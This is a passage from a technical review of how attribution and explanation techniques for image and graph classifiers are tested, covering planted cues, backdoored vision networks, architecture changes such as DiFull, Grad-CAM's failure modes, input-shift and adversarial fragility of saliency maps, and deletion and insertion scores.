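The numerator is the average distance from the suspect's explanation to the references, and the denominator is the average distance among the references. If the references differ from each other by 0.2 and the suspect differs from them by 0.3, the score is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt used LPIPS for $d$, which compares pictures using an image network's internal features and matches human judgements of similarity well. They averaged the score over 50 ordinary ImageNet images. A technique detected a network if the network's average score was higher than every reference's.

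The 24 networks belong to seven families. In three of these, most networks had noticeably lower accuracy, and Denain and Steinhardt call such anomalies stark. Some had trained on noisy images, one on images that made it rely on shape more than texture, and others on images altered to fool them (adversarial training). The remaining four families are subtle, with faults that mainly affect unusual inputs:

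- Backdoored networks misclassify any image that contains a certain trigger pattern.
- Spurious-cue networks trained on images of which 10% to 100% had the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner.
- Missing-class networks never saw one of the 1,000 classes, such as backpacks.
- One network trained on photographs with blurred faces.

Four of the five techniques produce attribution maps. The fifth, Caricatures, synthesises an image that exaggerates what a layer of the network responds to in the input. The table shows how many networks each technique detected.

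| Anomaly | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reliance on shape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
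| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

All five techniques detected the stark anomalies, except that three missed the network with the weakest adversarial training. But a drop in accuracy would usually have revealed these networks without an explanation technique. A developer would need help finding the subtle anomalies, and there the results depended heavily on the technique. Integrated Gradients detected every network with a spurious cue but only one of the six with a backdoor, while Caricatures did almost the reverse. None of the techniques detected the blurred faces or a missing class.

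With only 12 reference networks, a thirteenth normal network would rank highest by chance about one time in 13, so a single detection in a family is weak evidence. The results also depend on the choice of distance. When Denain and Steinhardt based LPIPS on other image networks, Guided Backpropagation detected one of the three missing-class networks, and Caricatures from one layer detected the blurred-face network. The number of backdoors that Guided Backpropagation detected ranged from one to five out of six.

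Some of the failures may not reflect flaws in the explanations. A backdoored network behaves normally on inputs that lack the trigger, and a random sample of 50 ImageNet images will probably contain none from a particular missing class. If the network treats these images as the reference models do, faithful explanations should look normal.

To address this problem, Denain and Steinhardt ran a second experiment on four kinds of subtle fault. For each, they took 40 normal images and 40 that should expose the fault, such as images with the trigger or from the missing class. They measured how often a fault-exposing image had a higher anomaly score than a normal one, where guessing would give 0.5. All four attribution techniques scored at least 0.94 on every backdoor, including Integrated Gradients, which had missed five of the six networks on ordinary images. So the maps react to a trigger, but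 the auditor must already have an image that contains it.

Missing classes remained hard to find even with the right images. Only 2 of 33 results exceeded 0.7, counting each layer used for Caricatures separately, and both were for a network trained without images of Welsh springer spaniels. Across all the faults, 54% of results lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the range that Denain and Steinhardt could not distinguish from chance.

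Integrated Gradients scored 0.77 or more for three of the spurious-cue networks but, unexpectedly, only 0.42 for the one that saw the printed number on every training image. This is probably because that network depended so heavily on the number that it also behaved abnormally on images without one, which would make its explanations unusual for both sets of images.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so failing them is more informative than passing. The references differed only in their random seeds, and half of the backdoored networks had the trigger in 30% to 50% of their training images. Passing also requires less than in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, because a map only has to look unusual, not point to the cue. Guided Backpropagation, which barely responded to randomised weights, detected as many networks as Integrated Gradients. A small change can produce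 a high score if the references differ from one another even less.

Some faults may need an explanation that refers to the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches, which conventional attribution techniques missed. Studies with human participants address the separate question of whether people can find a cue they have not been told about.

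### When the model does not use the cue as intended

Planted-cue tests rely on the experimenter knowing how the model uses the cue. High accuracy is only partial evidence of how the model uses it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph networks, notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed correct explanation to make its decision.

A graph network classifies structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Experimenters often plant a small pattern, or motif, that determines the label. A popular choice is the "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. If a network needs only the triangle, a technique that highlights the triangle is right, but it will lose marks on a benchmark that counts the whole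 house as the correct answer. The paper proposes searching for the smallest motif that is sufficient for each network and using that as the correct answer.

A network can also learn a looser rule than the intended one. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a network with an accuracy of 0.9964 on planted motifs, one of which was a group of four nodes with a link between every pair. The paper's technique, which generates a typical graph for each class, suggested that the network relied on a simpler property. The network misclassified six of seven other motifs with this property as the four-node motif. The original test data had hardly revealed this error.

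*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a network may predict one class because it finds no evidence for the other, as the networks without a watermark apparently did. In another of its datasets, the label depended on star-shaped motifs. Explanations that highlighted the stars looked correct, but the stars alone could be insufficient for the prediction because the networks also needed part of the random graph around them.

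Even the more careful designs do not fully rule out this problem. In the bird experiments, accuracy limits how often the rest of the photograph can change the predicted label. But most techniques explain the score behind the label, and the bird's colour could change that score without changing the label, so some attribution outside the altered region could be correct.

In SMERF, the large box contains 100 white pixels and the small one 16. If the letters are small enough, a network could detect the large box by counting white pixels across the whole image. It would answer perfectly in all 12 groups, but the letter and the small box would also add to the count and therefore to the score. This would not excuse the poor results on natural backgrounds, but it shows why a network's correct answers do not fully determine which map is correct.

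### Measuring what the model relies on

Newer benchmarks check the model's reliance on a cue directly. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by looking at examples in which the cue and the correct label disagree. Suppose the word "masterpiece" usually appears in positive film reviews. The informative cases are negative reviews that contain it, because a model that relies on the word will tend to label these positive. For a cue $b$ associated with the label $y_b$, *UNMASK* calculates

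$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = y_b \mid b \text{ present},\; y \neq y_b)$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one, and tests whether this rate is higher than a control rate from examples without the cue. If the model labels 30 of 100 such negative reviews positive, and only 10 of 100 without the word, chance is an unlikely explanation. The reviews may still differ in other ways, so the comparison serves as a screening step. Cues that pass go on to a test with specially edited texts.

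Yang and colleagues use backdoors because the trigger gives them direct control over the prediction. They retrain a network on data in which some images carry a trigger and a false label. Adding the trigger to an image then changes the prediction in up to 100% of cases. They apply an explanation technique to the false prediction and replace the pixels it ranks highest with those from the same image without the trigger. If the ranking is right, this removes the trigger and restores the original prediction.

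This design avoids some problems of ordinary removal tests, since the replacement pixels come from a real version of the image. The partly restored image is a mix of two images, both of kinds the network has seen. Yang and colleagues also require the score for the true class to recover, because a technique that found pixels that fool the network might lower the score for the false class without restoring the true one. They rate their own benchmark above earlier ones on four criteria they chose themselves, so the comparison is not neutral.

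A September 2026 benchmark drops the assumption that the model has learned the intended rule. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start from artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, whose combination determines the class. They remove one part $S_j$ at a time and record the effect on the model:

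$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

The resulting values are the correct explanation for that model, whether or not it classifies well. The original training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is a familiar kind of input. The researchers converted the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each outline into a time series by measuring its distance from a central point. For tabular data, they used a separate formula with three input features.

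They tested nine techniques, six of which appear below. Similarity measures how much a technique's scores overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking score measures whether relevant pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Technique | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, ranking | Time series, similarity | Tabular data, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
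| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | not tested | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | not tested |

No technique did well throughout. On silhouettes, LIME had the best ranking score and the worst similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and Kernel SHAP first divide the image into patches, which separates the bird from the background. This is enough for a high ranking score, but neither technique identified which parts of the bird mattered. Kernel SHAP's result on time series may partly reflect its settings, because it treated each moment as an independent feature and had few background examples.

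The gradient's near-perfect result on tabular data has a simpler explanation. Here the researchers could not remove a part, so they lowered one feature by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in the output. For such a small step,

$$g_j \approx \frac{1}{100}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

which is the gradient multiplied by a constant. The benchmark had in effect defined the gradient as the correct answer. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP explain the difference between the input and a baseline of 0, so their lower scores may only show that they answer a different question.

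Absent evidence also remains a problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied attribution to the features of a sparse autoencoder and tested it by adding sentiment words to texts or removing them. The attributions recovered the effects of added words better than chance, but not those of removed words.

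## Architecture manipulation: cutting or changing the model's connections

Cutting a network's connections can guarantee that its output does not depend on part of the input. If no path leads from a pixel to the output, changing the pixel cannot change the output, so a correct explanation must give that pixel zero attribution. Planting a cue in the training data offers no similar guarantee, because the experimenter still has to check that the network relies on the cue. Other changes to the architecture, such as swapping one component for another, have no obvious correct attribution, but they show how much an explanation depends on how the network is built.

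### Disconnecting the images in a grid

The grid pointing game arranges images of different classes in an $n \times n$ grid, gives the whole grid to a classifier and asks a technique to explain the score for one image's class. If $E^+_p$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the result for image $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{image } i} E^+_p}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} E^+_p}$$

A perfect map scores 1. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 for a 2-by-2 grid.

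*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* points out that this game is flawed because every image in the grid can influence every class score. In one grid with two kinds of dog, features of the lower-right dog affected the score for the upper-left dog's class. A map that highlighted both dogs would lose marks even though it might be correct.

The paper's stricter test, DiFull, rules this out by giving each image its own pass through the convolutional layers and its own classification head (the final part of the network, which turns features into class scores). This has the same effect as setting a filter's weights to zero wherever it would overlap a neighbouring image. It is safer than painting over the other images, because a network can still respond to the shape and position of a blank patch. The bottom-right image in the grid belongs to the same class as the top-left one, so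 a technique that highlights anything typical of the class, whether or not it affected the score, will highlight both.

DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, and only the classification heads are separate, so features just across a border can still affect a score. The results were very similar to DiFull's.

The original experiments used VGG11 and ResNet-18. Each test used 2,000 maps per technique and only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended the experiments to seven convolutional networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* and found the same pattern.

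| Technique, at its usual layer | Attribution on disconnected images | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients | None or almost none | The gradient through a cut connection is zero |
| Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image | Almost none | Covering a disconnected image does not change the score |
| Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM | None or almost none | Each position has its own weight |
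| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Substantial, mainly on the second image of the same class | One weight applies to a whole activation grid |
| RISE | Substantial for about half of the inputs | Pixels share credit with whatever else the same random mask left visible |

A Grad-CAM map that split its attribution equally between the two images of the same class would score 0.5. RISE used 1,000 random masks, and using 6,000 in some experiments gave similar results.

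Gradient-based techniques pass this test almost automatically, since the calculation multiplies by zero at every cut. Even Guided Backpropagation passes, although its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Grad-CAM fails this test despite passing theirs, so the two tests detect different faults. A technique can also get a perfect DiFull score and still produce maps that are hard to use. In the ordinary grid pointing game, gradient-based maps at the input were so noisy that positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right image as inside it.

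### Why Grad-CAM highlights regions that have no effect

Grad-CAM's failure comes from averaging gradients across positions. Suppose an activation grid has two positions, with activations of 2 at the top and 4 at the bottom, and the class score equals the top activation. The gradient is then $(1, 0)$. Grad-CAM averages it to 1/2 and multiplies the whole grid by that weight, which gives $(1, 2)$. The bottom position receives twice as much attribution as the top one, even though it had no effect on the score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give $(2, 0)$.

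Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved that this can happen in a small network with random weights. The network has $V$ convolutional filters, a pooling step and one linear layer, and the researchers set half of the linear layer's weights to zero so that the lower half of the image has essentially no effect. If the other weights have variance $\tau^2$, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least

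$$\frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert m \rVert$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image at that position, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the activation grid before and after pooling. With more than 20 filters, this bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the lower half.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound. With random weights, the sum inside Grad-CAM is as likely to be negative as positive, and the expected score is positive only because the final ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a trained network. They modified VGG16 so that its classifier ignored the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last activation grid, then trained it on ImageNet. The remaining rows still depend on much of the image, because each convolution draws on neighbouring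 positions, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output.

The network still ranked the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, but Grad-CAM highlighted parts of this dead zone. The researchers then built two sets of test images with two objects of the same class, one inside the zone and one outside. Grad-CAM and related techniques highlighted much of the lower part of these images. Like Grad-CAM, most related techniques use one weight per activation grid, but HiResCAM does not.

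### Comparing techniques at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of a network that comes after the last convolutional layer, while a gradient map explains the whole network. Comparing the two in their usual forms gives Grad-CAM an easier task. To correct for this, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* splits the network into two parts,

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

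and treats the first part as preprocessing. Every technique then explains the same second part, starting from the input, a middle layer or the last convolutional layer.

Much of Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM in the ordinary grid pointing game. At the input, Grad-CAM and most of its relatives had median scores below 0.25, worse than if they had spread attribution evenly across the grid.

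Blurring the gradient-based maps also helped. Input times gradient gives each pixel's contribution, and blurring adds up the contributions of a neighbourhood, so some of the noise cancels. After blurring, the rank correlation between the localisation scores of Integrated Gradients at the input and Grad-CAM at the last layer rose from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet-18. Blurring improved input times gradient on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18.

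The researchers suspected batch normalisation, a step in ResNet-18 that recentres activations around zero and so can scramble the signs of their contributions. To test this, they used a VGG11 with batch normalisation, and blurring no longer gave a systematic improvement. The technique can therefore work well or badly depending on one component of the network.

LRP did well at every layer in the extended study, but only with suitable settings. The setting $\gamma$, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, led to poor localisation at values up to 0.01 and good localisation at the commonly used value of 0.25. Rao and colleagues suggest that a high $\gamma$ preserves the signs from the last layer down to the input, so the maps look well localised partly because they neglect negative contributions in the intermediate layers.

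### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance is the requirement from Sundararajan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that networks with the same outputs receive the same explanations:

$$f(x) = g(x) \text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E(f, x) = E(g, x) \text{ for all } x$$

The gradient satisfies this because a derivative depends only on the function. Integrated Gradients does too, as do techniques that only query the model, if they use the same queries. Techniques with special rules for internal layers may not satisfy it.

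A version of LRP called the $z^+$ rule shows how the requirement can fail. It passes a relevance score $R$ from each unit to the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ above,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0,\, a_i w_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, a_k w_{kj})}\; R_j$$

Two networks can both compute $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ but get different relevance maps from the $z^+$ rule at the input $(1, 4)$. The first network connects only $x_1$ to the output, and its map is $(1, 0)$. The second sums three hidden units, $h_1 = x_1$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $h_3 = -x_2$. The last two always cancel, so the output is still $x_1$. At this input they contribute 4 and −4, but the rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the relevance between $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the ratio 1 to 4. The resulting map is $(0.2,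 0.8)$, which assigns most of the relevance to $x_2$ although $x_2$ never affects the output. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ for both networks.

Rao and colleagues did the same to VGG19 in the DiFull test. They added a layer with two extra units that collected the activations of all the disconnected images, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative. The network's outputs stayed the same, but nearly all of the LRP attribution moved to the disconnected images.

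Such a network has to be built deliberately, but ordinary engineering raises the same issue. A developer can merge a batch normalisation layer into the layer next to it without changing the network's outputs. LRP software can handle these layers in several ways, including merging them, and the choice can change the map. That difference doesn't help someone who wants to know which pixels affected a diagnosis.

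The requirement is harder to defend when the aim is to explain a network's internals. The second network above does use $x_2$ in its calculation. A developer who deleted $h_2$ to make the network smaller would change its output from 1 to −3, and an explanation identical to that of the first network would not show this. The LRP map is still inadequate, because a good account of the internals would include both $h_2$ and $h_3$ and the fact that they cancel, and the map shows only half of this.

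A technique meant to describe a model's internal computation therefore needs a different test, such as whether it correctly predicts the effect of removing a unit.

### Replacing ReLU with a smoother function

Some experiments change the network's components and look for better explanations. A common change replaces ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth curve

$$\mathrm{Softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$$

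Replacing ReLU with softplus in the one-variable network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ raises the gradient at $x = 2$ from 0 to about 0.27. But the output also changes, from 1 to about 0.69, so the new gradient explains a slightly different model.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity while randomising the weights of an Inception image network. This score extends the completeness requirement by checking whether attributions account for changes in the output, and lower is better. For Integrated Gradients, average infidelity was 2.8 in the trained network and reached about 12.7 million during the randomisation. Replacing ReLU with Softplus reduced infidelity substantially, as did replacing max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a small area, with a smooth equivalent.

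They think that random weights make the network's output less smooth, so the software needs more steps to approximate the integral accurately. If so, at least part of the improvement comes from a more accurate approximation, which more steps would also provide without changing the model. Oddly, randomising only the last layer lowered the infidelity score from 2.8 to 0.06, even though that layer links the features to the classes.

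### How training the final classifier changes the maps

Developers often take a large network that someone else has trained, freeze its weights and train only a small classifier, or probe, on top. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found that how the probe is trained can affect the explanations more than how the rest of the network was trained.

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, converts the class scores $y_c$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

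$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training does not favour one version over another. But most explanations are of a single score. Suppose class A has the score $x_1$ and class B has the score $x_2$. Adding $2x_2$ to both gives $x_1 + 2x_2$ and $3x_2$. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of A's score changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, so $x_2$ now appears to be the more important feature.

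Gairola and colleagues built two probes that differed in this way and always gave the same predictions. The LRP maps for the two probes scored 65.7% and 11.9% in the grid pointing game. The scores being explained are different functions, so this does not breach implementation invariance. Even gradient maps would differ, unless the user explained the probabilities or the difference between two scores.

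Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so adding a constant to every score changes the probabilities, and training penalises the shift. The researchers trained probes with both objectives on the same frozen ResNet-50 networks. Three of the networks (MoCov2, BYOL and DINO) had learned from unlabelled images, and one (CLIP) from images paired with text. The table gives the grid pointing scores of their LRP maps.

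| Frozen network | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved, but Grad-CAM and input times gradient did not improve consistently on ordinary networks. Adding ordinary layers to make a three-layer probe lowered the scores on ImageNet, but adding B-cos layers, whose design encourages their weights to align with the inputs, raised them. With DINO, a three-layer B-cos probe raised the score for Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89% and the classifier's accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%.

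Better localisation does not necessarily mean more faithful explanations. In the grid pointing game, every image can influence every score, and a probe trained with binary cross-entropy may depend less on the other images, so the maps could have been equally faithful to both probes. Comparing techniques tested on different models can still be misleading, since the training objective alone can produce a gap of 40 percentage points.

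### Three object detectors

Object detectors have more varied architectures than simple classifiers, because they must locate objects as well as name them. Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised the weights of three detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on the class label and the coordinates of the box around the object. They scored the maps by eye, out of 7, for 15 detections. Adding SmoothGrad never changed the result.

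| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the technique. This is true of the first two rows, but the technique made a large difference for Faster R-CNN, where Guided Backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained as the weights became random. The pattern also kept the SSIM between old and new maps high, even when its centre moved.

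Guided Backpropagation got a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because this detector has no ReLUs. The technique differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, so the software was computing the plain gradient, which had already passed the weight test in 2018. The score is therefore not evidence that Guided Backpropagation works on modern detectors, and the case that EfficientDet-D0 is easier to explain is weaker.

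The paper is also inconsistent about which combinations pass. Its discussion of SSIM counts every combination as passing because all the maps changed to some degree, but its captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing.

For label randomisation, the researchers trained a version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris, with random class labels and noisy box coordinates, until it reached 80% average precision on its training images. None of the techniques failed, although for some objects only the intensity and texture of the map changed. The paper concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both randomisation tests, but it reports the label test only for SSD.

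### Larger models

Making a network deeper also changes its architecture. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* tested in 2026 whether larger, more capable models have clearer explanations. It compared 11 image models, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 302.8 million, and applied five explanation techniques to chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets and X-rays of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). Each dataset has masks that mark the relevant region, and the study measured how well the explanation maps matched them.

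Of 90 statistical comparisons between models of different sizes in the same family, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest model did best in 11, and smaller models matched or beat it in the other 31. Most differences were small. Pretraining had no consistent benefit either. Of 60 comparisons, 15 favoured the pretrained model, 15 favoured the one trained from scratch and 30 showed no significant difference.

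The absolute scores were low. One measure takes as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains and calculates the share that fall inside the mask. A random map should therefore score about the mask's share of the image.

| Dataset | Average share of image in mask | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 |

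On the pneumothorax images, many of the maps were no better than chance, although the models classified the X-rays reasonably well. The study suggests that the models may have relied on something outside the marked region, such as an imaging artefact. If so, a faithful map would also score close to zero, and a larger model or a better explanation technique would not necessarily raise the score.

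## Input perturbation: small changes and feature removal

Input perturbation covers two different tests. A stability test changes the input without changing the model's output and checks that the explanation stays the same. A removal test erases the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks that the output changes.

### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used the kind of shift that the two-input model illustrated earlier. They added the same vector $m$ to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. If a unit in the first layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$, its counterpart in the adjusted network has the bias $b - w^\top m$, so that

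$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Everything after the first layer receives the same values as before, so the outputs and gradients are identical and only the encoding of the data differs. Kindermans and colleagues require the explanation to stay the same too, and call this input invariance.

Two networks classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. One encoded black pixels as 0 and white pixels as 1, and the other encoded them as −1 and 0. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced identical maps for both networks because neither multiplies by the input. Input times gradient failed because it gives a score of zero to any pixel encoded as 0, which is the black background in the first network and the fully white pixels of the digit in the second.

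Integrated Gradients passed the test when its baseline was a black image but failed when it was a vector of zeros, which means black in one encoding and white in the other. Kindermans and colleagues then tried shifts that varied across the image, such as a checkerboard and a hand-drawn cat. Integrated Gradients now failed with the black baseline too, and a faint cat appeared in the explanation of a handwritten digit. Of the techniques that divide the output among the pixels, only PatternAttribution passed every version of the test, because it derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift does not alter.

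The failures of Integrated Gradients are less serious than they look in the cat example. The adjusted network processes $x + m$ exactly as the original processes $x$, so if the user also adds $m$ to the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same map for both networks, whatever the shift. In practice, someone who receives a model without knowing how its developer encoded the data might choose a baseline that doesn't mean what they think it means. A person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that the problem would be less obvious in audio or text.

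### Tiny changes that redraw the map

Changing only the input can have a similar effect. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that two nearly identical images with the same predicted class can get very different explanations. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) found that the new explanation could even be chosen in advance. They searched for faint changes to a photograph that would bring its map close to another photograph's while keeping all the class scores nearly the same. A picture of a dog could end up with the map of a cat. They tested six techniques on VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other architectures.

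Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs that produce the same output form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a hill, and the gradient is at right angles to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. A function of two variables is enough to show this:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(100\, x_2)$$

At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$. At $x_2 = \pi/100$, about 0.03, the sine is zero again, so the output is the same, but the gradient is $(1, -1)$.

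For a smooth network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that if $E$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby inputs with the same output

$$\lVert E(x) - E(\tilde{x}) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, \tilde{x})$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that region and $d$ is the distance along the surface. ReLU networks are a bad case because their surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks. Computing the explanation through a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU rounds off the kinks, and this largely recovered the original maps. SmoothGrad helped about as much but needed 10 to 50 times the computation.

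### Is the technique or the model at fault?

In the two-variable example, the gradient is correct at both points. The local effect of $x_2$ reverses between them, so an explanation that stayed the same would misreport it. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* offers experimental evidence that the model is at least partly responsible for such changes in explanations. The researchers kept the explanation techniques the same and changed how they trained the network, a small classifier for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). They used smoother activation functions, kept the weights small and penalised curvature directly. The gradient maps then changed much less when random noise was added to the images, and combining all three measures worked best. In the ordinary network, noise that lowered accuracy only mildly still changed the maps considerably, so the problem can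 occur without an attacker.

But a correct gradient can still be the wrong thing to show. The ripple in the example never moves the output by more than 0.01, yet the gradient gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$. A doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan could have changed the diagnosis is asking about larger changes. The gradient averaged over a whole ripple is $(1, 0)$, which answers the doctor's question better and is also stable. I therefore think the fault lies in the mismatch between technique and question. The same unstable map is accurate about very small changes and misleading about large ones, and a stability test cannot distinguish these cases.

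### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests measure larger changes directly. The usual version comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, the paper that introduced the random-masking technique of that name. Their deletion score takes a model, an image and a map, and works as follows:

1. Record the model's probability for the predicted class on the intact image.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels that remain to a constant value.
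3. Record the probability again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. The insertion score instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

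Suppose an image has four patches, which add 0.5 (the bird's head), 0.3 (a wing), 0.1 (a branch) and 0 (sky) to the probability of "junco". If $h_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $n$ steps, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{h_{k-1} + h_k}{2}$$

| Order of removal | Intact | 1 patch gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | All gone | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, wing, branch, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
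| Sky, branch, wing, head | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 |

Inserting the patches in the better order gives probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and an area of 0.66. In this additive model the deletion and insertion scores always sum to 0.9, so the insertion score adds no information beyond the deletion score. The sum is no longer fixed when features duplicate each other. If either the head or the wing were enough for the full 0.9, deleting only the head would leave the probability at 0.9, and inserting only the head would raise it from 0 to 0.9.

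Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for the insertion and deletion scores. For insertion they used a blurred background, which produces fewer sharp edges than a plain one. On a plain background, the shape of the inserted region could itself affect the classifier's output. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon. For deletion they preferred a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

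These scores need no human annotations, so a map that highlights the road beneath a car can score well if the network relies on the road. On ResNet-50, RISE had the best deletion score (0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM) and the best insertion score (0.727, against 0.694 and 0.677). The comparison favours RISE somewhat, because both RISE and the test hide parts of an image and record the probability. It also lacks a random ranking, so readers can't tell what score chance would produce.

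The insertion and deletion scores remain standard. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanations for models that analyze tissue slides, recommends checking RISE maps with either these scores or the retraining test described next.

### The half-erased image

The central objection to deletion is that a half-erased photograph is out of distribution. The network wasn't trained on images like it, so the predicted probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

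Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact images to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it.

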